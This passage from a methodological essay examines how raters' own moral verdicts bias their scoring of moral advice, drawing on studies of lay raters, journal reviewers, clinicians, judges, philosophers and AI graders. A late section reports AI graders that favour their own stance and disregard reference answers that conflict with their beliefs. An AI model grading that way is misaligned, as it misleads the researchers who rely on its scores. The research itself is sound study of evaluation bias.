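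On the same lines, an undecided person rates the highest-stage arguments about one point more acceptable than the lowest-stage ones, on both sides of the issue. For someone with a strong view, agreement also adds about one point, so stage matters more than a figure of 6% suggests.

### High scores and dogmatism

According to the guide *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*, Biggs and Colesante (2015) studied two American samples with 772 people in all. After they controlled for which stages people preferred, higher C-scores went with more dogmatism and less democratic attitudes. If the C-score measures the ability to rise above one's own opinion, people with high scores should be less dogmatic than others. The test did meet Lind's own criteria for validity, such as the order in which people preferred the stages.

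One possible explanation is that the formula gives a high score to a dogmatic person who accepts every appeal to the law and rejects everything else, because the type of argument accounts for nearly all of the variation in their ratings. Someone who weighs each argument in its context may rate two appeals to the law differently and score lower.

Lind wrote in 2021 that all studies so far had clearly confirmed the test's validity, and did not cite Biggs and Colesante. Faiciuc (2023) reports three studies in which another moral reasoning questionnaire reflected impartial benevolence better than Lind's test did. A researcher choosing raters for a study of advice therefore shouldn't rely on the C-score alone.

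### Telling raters to ignore their opinion

The easiest way to get raters to judge reasoning apart from its conclusion is to tell them to do so. Research on logic gives some reason to think this could help. In a typical task, people read that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, then say whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion does follow, and the instructions warn people to treat the premises as true even if they seem false. More intelligent people are better at these tasks.

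Intelligence makes no such difference when people aren't warned. University students who graded other people's thinking about abortion favoured their own side, and the more intelligent students did so just as much as the rest. One explanation is that intelligence helps people set a belief aside only once they realize they should. But the tasks also differ in other ways. A syllogism is either valid or invalid, whereas the strength of a moral argument is a matter of degree.

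Instructions don't remove the effect of belief on how people judge arguments about public issues. Edwards and Smith gave an instruction and still found a large effect. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also gave one, and the effect was about 40% smaller than in an earlier experiment. The two experiments had different participants and materials, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

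The wording of the instruction may matter. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the death penalty experiment with two instructions. Asking students whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction largely removed the bias, while asking them to be objective and unbiased made little difference. Ruth could ask herself a similar question about the advice to decline, which relies on a guess about what the friend would want. She might notice that she accepts such guesses when they favour eating the meal.

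Raters may not be able to set their opinions aside when instructed to, even if they want to. Lind reports that people can fake more advanced moral preferences on request but can't fake a higher C-score, although faking a good result is a different task from setting one's opinion aside. Lind also reports that certain kinds of group discussion about dilemmas improve people's scores, so training raters may work better than just instructing them.

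### Asking separate questions

Another simple change is to ask separate questions about the verdict and the reasons. Raters who think the advice is wrong can then say so without marking down the reasoning. However, their opinion of the verdict may still influence how they rate the reasons, through a halo effect.

LaLlave also asked people how realistic each argument about the war seemed and whether it evoked constructive or destructive feelings. Knowing how realistic someone found an argument reduced the error in predicting whether they accepted it by 44%, and knowing their feelings reduced it by 38%. Both reductions are larger than the one from knowing the argument's side. This doesn't prove a halo effect, because people have good reason to accept realistic arguments. But they may also have found an argument realistic because they liked it, and we can't tell from the scales which came first.

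Comparing people's ratings with their prior verdicts can show whether they judge moral reasoning apart from its conclusion. Correlations between scales can't show this, and neither can the ten-question score in the study by Aharoni and colleagues. If Ruth already favors eating, and she gives the reasoning in the advice to eat a 6 and the reasoning in the equally good advice to decline a 4, her reasoning ratings have a two-point agreement effect. That would be smaller than the three-point effect in her overall ratings, but the new question would not have isolated the reasoning.

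Asking raters about the verdict before the reasons could reduce agreement bias or increase it. This order lets them express their disagreement first, but it also reminds them of it just before they score the reasons. A researcher can give each order to a random half of the panel and compare the agreement effects.

### Hiding the verdict

In experiments by Deans-Browne and Singmann, people rated nearly identical sentences higher when the conclusion matched their own politics. This difference could not have appeared if the conclusion had been hidden, because raters can't favour a verdict they don't know.

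The conclusion of moral advice is harder to hide. Even without its opening words, the advice to eat the meal still states that the meal will be unpleasant for a few minutes and that refusing would hurt the friend for longer, so raters can still tell what the adviser recommends. An editor could cut that comparison too and leave only a list of considerations, but then raters couldn't judge whether the verdict follows from the reasons, which is the most important part of reasoning quality.

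Hiding the verdict works only for the early part of an answer, where the adviser sets out the facts and the considerations on each side. Researchers can test how well the verdict is hidden by asking raters to guess it. If raters are right only about half the time, it is well hidden.

Raters could also score the considerations before seeing the full advice, then score them again afterward. If Ruth lowers her score after learning that the adviser recommends declining, the text of the considerations can't be the reason. But she may stick to her first score to look consistent, which would make the effect of the verdict seem smaller than it is.

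### Comparing reasons for the same verdict

A researcher can instead keep the verdict fixed and change the reasons. Each rater reads two pieces of advice to eat the meal, one well reasoned and one with a flaw, such as a contradiction or no mention of the friend's feelings. Both match Ruth's prior verdict, and neither matches Omar's. Invented scores might look like this:

| | Good reasons to eat | Flawed reasons to eat | Difference |
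|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Omar | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Ruth's scores are three points higher than Omar's, but both rated the good reasons two points higher than the flawed ones. The agreement effect shifts both of a rater's scores by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The researcher can therefore see which reasons are better without balancing the panel or knowing anyone's prior verdict.

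This works as long as agreement doesn't change how closely people read. If people look for flaws mainly in advice they dislike, Ruth might miss the contradiction and give the two pieces a 6 and a 5. The evidence is fairly encouraging. Deans-Browne and colleagues found that agreement raised ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount, so people who accepted a claim separated good arguments for it from bad ones about as well as people who rejected it. The flaw shouldn't be too obvious, though. Nearly anyone can see that a laptop can't feel underappreciated, so catching that mistake is weak evidence of how someone will judge real advice.

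The same comparison can test the raters. Someone who gives good and flawed reasons for their own side the same rating is probably not judging the reasoning in the rest of the study either. Unlike the C-score, this check measures the difference between the two ratings in points and requires no theory of moral stages.

Its main limitation is that it can't compare an AI and a human columnist who reach different verdicts. To compare them, the researcher has to ask both to argue for the same verdict or correct for the verdicts raters already held.

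### One verdict on different grounds

Advisers who reach the same verdict can still differ in the quality of their reasoning. *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, which compares people and AI models, gives an example. Someone asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

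Stealing a car is wrong, but the excuse fails because the theft has nothing to do with whether the driver should pay the toll. A rater who looked only at the verdict would give the people and the models the same score, although the people who called the excuse irrelevant had identified the problem more precisely. Across excuses like this one, people chose "irrelevant" most often, in 38% of their answers, while the three leading models in the study chose "morally wrong" in 57% of theirs.

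The same three models, all from 2025, matched the majority of people on 88% to 89% of cases overall, but the moral principles that models and people picked as grounds overlapped much less. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides picked by the number either side picked. If one side picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is one third.

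| Kind of case | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The right-hand column includes weaker open models as well as the three leading ones. Its figures are low, but the figures for two people are only a little higher, so the column doesn't show a sharp difference between people and AI. People who agree on a verdict also often give different reasons for it. The preference for "morally wrong" over "irrelevant" is better evidence of a real difference, although the human answers came from only five people with a broadly Central European background.

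The result means that raters in a study shouldn't mark down a list of reasons just because it differs from their own. A rater who prefers advice that appeals to promises because they think about the case that way shows an agreement effect for reasons instead of verdicts. This effect remains even when all the advice reaches the same verdict.

### Checklists

A checklist replaces one broad judgment with many narrow ones. The checklists in *MoReBench* contain more than 23,000 criteria, such as considerations an answer should identify and trade-offs it should weigh. Ruth and Omar may disagree about how well reasoned the advice is, but they can probably agree on whether it mentions the trouble the friend has taken.

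Arguments for opposite conclusions can score nearly the same on a checklist, as they did when experts disagreed about some of the *MoReBench* scenarios. But an AI judge did the scoring, so the result doesn't show that human raters with their own opinions would apply the criteria as evenly.

Opinions can also enter when someone writes the checklist. Here is an invented one for the two pieces of advice about dinner:

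| Does the advice mention ... | Advice to eat | Advice to decline |
|---|---|---|
| the trouble the friend has taken? | Yes | Yes |
| what the meal is like for the guest? | Yes | Yes |
| what will happen at future dinners? | Yes | Yes |
| how a refusal would hurt the friend? | Yes | No |
| the problem with pretending to like the food? | No | Yes |

Each piece of advice gets four out of five. If Ruth had written the checklist and forgotten to ask about pretending, the advice to eat would get four out of four and the advice to decline would get three. Every answer would still be accurate, and raters on both sides would agree on it, but the choice of questions would be biased. Researchers can reduce this bias by having people with opposing verdicts write the checklist together, or by keeping only the criteria that both sides consider relevant.

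Checklists are also better at recording whether advice mentions a consideration than whether the adviser understood it. Advice that names all five points and then recommends something at random would get full marks on this list. Adding a criterion about whether the recommendation follows from the points would catch that, but applying it requires the broad judgment that the checklist was supposed to avoid.

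### Can a wrong verdict show that the reasoning is bad?

In arithmetic, a wrong answer proves that the working contains a mistake. One could object that a wrong verdict in ethics is likewise evidence of bad reasoning, and that raters who ignore the verdict lose this evidence. If someone advises shooting a neighbour's dog because it barks, the verdict alone is good evidence that the adviser has overlooked the dog's suffering or given it far too little weight. A rating method that gave this advice top marks for reasoning would be a poor one.

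The objection that a wrong verdict is evidence of bad reasoning is strongest when nearly everyone rejects the verdict. Agreement bias distorts comparisons between advisers least in those cases, because few advisers would defend such a verdict. The objection is weaker when the verdict is contested. If a panel of 100 raters splits 70 to 30 between two incompatible verdicts, at least 30 of them are wrong. If all the raters marked down the reasoning of advice they disagreed with, at least 30 would be using a false belief as evidence.

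A verdict that seems wrong is also more useful to raters as a reason to look for a flaw in the reasoning than as a flaw in itself. A teacher who sees a wrong answer goes back through the working to find the mistake, then takes off marks for it. Raters can do the same if the researcher asks them to identify the flaw in the reasoning whenever they give a low score. The researcher can then show the alleged flaw to people who agree with the verdict. If they also consider it a flaw, the low score reflects more than disagreement. If only people who reject the verdict see a flaw, the score is harder to interpret, because they may be more perceptive or just more hostile.

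One part of moral reasoning, the weighing of considerations, can't be separated from the verdict even in this way. Ruth and Omar can agree that the advice to decline mentions the friend's effort, gets its facts right and reaches a verdict that fits its reasons. But when Ruth complains that it gives too little weight to the friend's feelings, she is close to saying that the guest should eat the meal. Omar can't accept that criticism without giving up much of his case for declining. Researchers can still score the weighing, but they should keep that score separate from the others and expect it to show the largest agreement effect.

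## Do ethicists, other experts and AI judges avoid the problem?

Expertise alone doesn't remove the agreement effect, so researchers who choose expert raters may still need to do the extra work of recording raters' verdicts or scoring reasons separately. Scientists and clinicians favour conclusions they already accept, much as lay people do. Judges resisted a related political bias, but only on questions of law. There is little direct evidence about AI graders of moral advice.

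### Journal reviewers and unwelcome results

Scientific reviewers should be good at judging a method apart from its result, because that is a large part of their job. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested this with 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology, 67 of whom returned a review. They read about an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity undermines their interest in it, an effect behaviourists strongly denied. The introduction and methods were the same for everyone. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view, and for another Mahoney swapped the labels on the data so that the same numbers contradicted it.

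The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Rating | Results support reviewers' view | Results contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of the data | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Because the methods were identical, the 1.8-point gap between the two groups' ratings is an agreement effect. The rating scale is as wide as a 1-to-7 scale, so the effect is larger than the 1.2 points found among lay people in the policy experiment. The estimate is rough because the groups had only 12 and 14 reviewers. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' opinions from the journal they worked for instead of asking them.

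The manuscript accidentally said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Ten of the 14 reviewers who read unwelcome results noticed this mistake, compared with three of the 12 who read welcome ones. The reviewers who read welcome results gave high marks partly because most of them missed it. Experts' skill at finding flaws doesn't make their ratings fair if they use it mainly on conclusions they dislike.

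Another group saw no results and rated the methods 3.4 on average, between the averages of the other two groups. Mahoney suggested that journals could ask reviewers to judge a study's methods before they see its results. This is easier in science than in ethics, where the reasons usually reveal the verdict.

Later experiments found a similar pattern. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial, reporting either a positive finding or no difference between treatments. Reviewers gave the positive version higher scores for its methods and found more errors in the other one. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, describes an experiment at a psychology conference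 that also suggested a preference for positive results. But reviewers may like a positive finding because it is more newsworthy, even if they didn't expect it, so Mahoney's experiment, though smaller, is closer to a test of agreement.

### Clinicians who disagree with an AI

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental health professionals and psychology students who received triage advice from a mock AI system about what care patients needed and how urgently. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted them.

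Greater scepticism among experts isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time. By the same calculation as for Ruth, a novice who is right 60% of the time should give matching advice a 78% chance of being correct and contrary advice a 61% chance. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the figures are 95% and 21%. The expert should therefore show a much larger agreement effect when judging whether advice is correct. Recruiting experts to reduce the effect may increase it, even if every expert reasons perfectly.

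That calculation assumes that the adviser and the rater make unrelated mistakes. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples with help from an AI. They aligned more closely with its recommendations when these matched their own errors. Time pressure seemed to weaken the tendency. Unlike pathologists, raters of moral advice have no better count to check their judgments against.

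### Judges and questions of law

The best evidence that professional training can help comes from law. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, gave two invented cases to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one, the defendants had left refillable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against littering. Half read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border illegally, and half read that they were for construction workers building a border fence. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a centre that supported abortion rights in one version and opposed them in the other. In both cases, the identities of the people involved had no bearing on what the law meant.

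Kahan and colleagues also measured participants' cultural values, such as their support for social hierarchy and individual responsibility. The table shows how much more likely participants were to find a violation when that ruling suited their values, averaged over the two cases.

| Group | Effect in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
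| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges' values had no detectable effect on their rulings. A small effect is still possible, because the results are only about three times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of five points. But the judges divided along the same cultural lines as the public on the risks of climate change and legal marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training helps people notice which features of a case matter, but protects them from bias only when they are reasoning about law.

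The experiment tested the influence of group values, not whether judges rate an argument fairly after rejecting its conclusion. Large majorities of the judges and lawyers also reached the same rulings, whereas moral philosophers do not agree that widely on contested cases.

An earlier study by Redding and Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues discuss, suggests that this difference matters. Judges' politics affected whether they thought the death penalty was constitutional, but not whether they would admit evidence about its power to deter crime. Kahan and colleagues argue that the effect on constitutional views isn't evidence of bias, because the constitutional question requires a value judgment. They may be right about the law, but rating a moral verdict also requires a value judgment, so it resembles the constitutional question more than the question about evidence.

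### Philosophers

Moral philosophers are the most obvious experts to ask about moral advice. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether irrelevant details of presentation influence philosophers' verdicts. They gave moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order influenced all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

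In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the wording, for instance by describing the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as other academics. Making participants pause to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce these effects, and neither did expertise on the specific issue.

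These experiments test whether the order and wording of cases affect philosophers' verdicts, which is a different bias from the agreement effect. A philosopher might have either bias without the other. Still, the results count against assuming that philosophical training protects people from bias in general. Researchers also have reason to measure philosophers' prior verdicts carefully, because order and wording influenced even those who said they already had a stable opinion.

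A direct test would be to have ethicists rate good and flawed arguments for verdicts they reject. They might do well, since many of them regularly mark essays whose conclusions they think are false. But Hofmann suggests, by analogy with findings from psychology, that bioethicists may overvalue a position they already hold, much as owners overvalue their possessions. Hofmann did not measure how ethicists rate arguments. The academics and clergy who compared GPT-4 with *The Ethicist* could have supplied some evidence if the researchers had first recorded the raters' own verdicts.

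### Do AI graders have verdicts of their own?

Researchers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers because this is cheap and fast. The grader scores an answer or chooses the better of two. A grader that consistently favours some moral verdicts could score advice by whether the advice reaches them, even though a model has no party or reputation to defend.

Models have fairly stable moral leanings. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. When the models rated each course of action on a scale, their views stayed much the same across different wordings, but their yes-or-no answers were less reliable. GPT-5.6-Luna's bias towards affirmative verdicts was 42% of the maximum possible, even after Huang balanced the order and labels of the answers.

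Someone who wants to record a model's prior verdict should therefore average its answers to many rating questions. Recording a prior verdict is in one respect easier with a model than with a person, because the model can give its verdict in one conversation and grade the advice in another, without access to the first. Asking for the verdict then can't bias the grade toward it.

In *MillStone* (2025), a set of tests on controversial issues, Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a stance when asked neutrally. It stopped refusing once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. A grader always sees arguments, so a model's refusal to state an opinion is poor evidence that its scores will be neutral.

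### Do they score advice by those verdicts?

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, came close to testing this. They collected questions on which people disagree, including 143 moral dilemmas, and gave them to five models. The models fairly often chose a neutral option when they answered directly, but were much more likely to favour one side when they graded arguments for both.

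Favouring one side doesn't prove an agreement effect, because another copy of the same model wrote the arguments and may have written better ones for that side. Radharapu and colleagues also found that the graders gave weight to the quality and presentation of the reasoning. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o gave very low scores to one-word answers, whereas a grader that scored only the verdict would have given a high score to a bare "yes" or "no" that it agreed with. But when two copies of a model debated a question, the copy that judged the debate tended to keep its initial stance.

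Researchers could measure the agreement effect in models as they would in human raters, by recording each model's verdict and comparing its scores for advice on both sides. They would need models with opposing verdicts, because with only one model they couldn't tell an agreement effect from a difference in the quality of the advice.

Mistakes in grading factual answers give some reason to expect agreement bias in ratings of moral advice. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes how graders may overlook faulty reasoning if the final answer is correct. For example, a grader might accept the argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. If a grader treats the moral verdict it favours as the correct answer, it may be just as lenient with bad reasons for that verdict.

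### Instructions and reference answers

A researcher can give the grader a reference answer and tell it to use that instead of its own opinion. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models would do this on factual questions. The researchers replaced the true reference answer with a false one, then asked the models to mark answers according to the reference. The table shows how often four graders marked answers to science questions correctly by the false reference, when it was a random answer of the same type as the true one. A grader that marked every answer wrong would score 50%.

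| Grader | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The older graders often rejected answers that matched the reference, apparently because the reference was false and conflicted with their own beliefs. When Lee and colleagues used replacement answers that fitted a model's beliefs, its accuracy hardly changed. So the models could follow the instruction, but often didn't when it conflicted with their beliefs. More detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step gave only limited help.

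GPT-5, which is no longer a new model, lost less than three percentage points in every test, so the problem may be small in current graders, at least for facts. It is less clear that a model would set aside a moral verdict as readily.

Even a grader who followed the reference answer perfectly would not solve the problem in ethics, because the reference contains its writer's verdict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that graders who rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. If the reference for the dinner recommends eating, advice to decline will lose marks whatever the grader thinks. A fairer method would supply a good reference answer for each verdict and tell the grader to use the one that matches the advice.

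AI graders are more reliable when they only have to report what an answer recommends. Huang had models from two companies record the decision stated in each free-text answer, and the models agreed 99.3% of the time. A researcher could use models this way to identify the verdicts in thousands of pieces of advice, then compare them with the verdicts human raters gave beforehand.

### Choosing a panel

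Researchers often check a panel by how closely its members agree. But as Mahoney pointed out, reviewers could agree perfectly because they share the same bias. Suppose again that a match is worth one point and that the advice against some verdict V is better by 0.3 points. Panels with different shares of V's supporters would give these results:

| Share who hold V | Lead of the better advice | Pairs of raters who prefer the same advice |
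|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 50% |
| 70% | −0.1 | 58% |
| 100% | −0.7 | 100% |

The unanimous panel has the largest error, and the researcher can't correct it by comparing camps because there is only one. An expert panel can easily contain a single camp if its members come from one church or one school of philosophy. A precise comparison can also need about 1,000 raters, and there are too few experts to supply that many.

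A politically mixed panel can cancel out political bias, but it doesn't add expertise. In the littering case, 77% of people with hierarchical and individualist values found a violation when the containers were for migrants, and 41% did when they were for construction workers. Among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, the figures were 52% and 74%. A panel with equal numbers from each group would find a violation 64.5% of the time in the first version and 57.5% in the second, which shrinks the effect of the defendants' identity to seven points. But most of this panel would find a violation in both versions, while most judges and lawyers found none in either. For moral advice, it makes more sense to balance a panel by its members' verdicts than by their parties.

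Using several AI models doesn't guarantee a variety of views. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that groups of smaller models from different companies can reduce bias, but also that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In Huang's experiment, the models broadly agreed about which dilemmas made it more acceptable to break a moral rule for the greater good. Ten models might therefore all take the same side in many cases. Asking one of them for 1,000 scores would estimate its opinion very precisely, but wouldn't show whether that opinion affects the scores.

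In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, researchers checked their AI grader by scoring all the answers again with a model from another company, hiding the countries' names, and having two people score 50 pairs of answers without seeing the grader's scores. The main conclusions held up. A researcher can't easily hide the verdict in moral advice, so they would have to compare the grader's scores with those of people on both sides of the case.

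No group of raters is reliably free of agreement bias, so it makes sense to divide the work. Experts can check the facts and look for flaws in the advice supporting each verdict, and AI models can record what each piece of advice recommends. A large panel of people who are known to hold opposing verdicts is best suited to give the ratings, because the researcher can measure how much agreement affects them.
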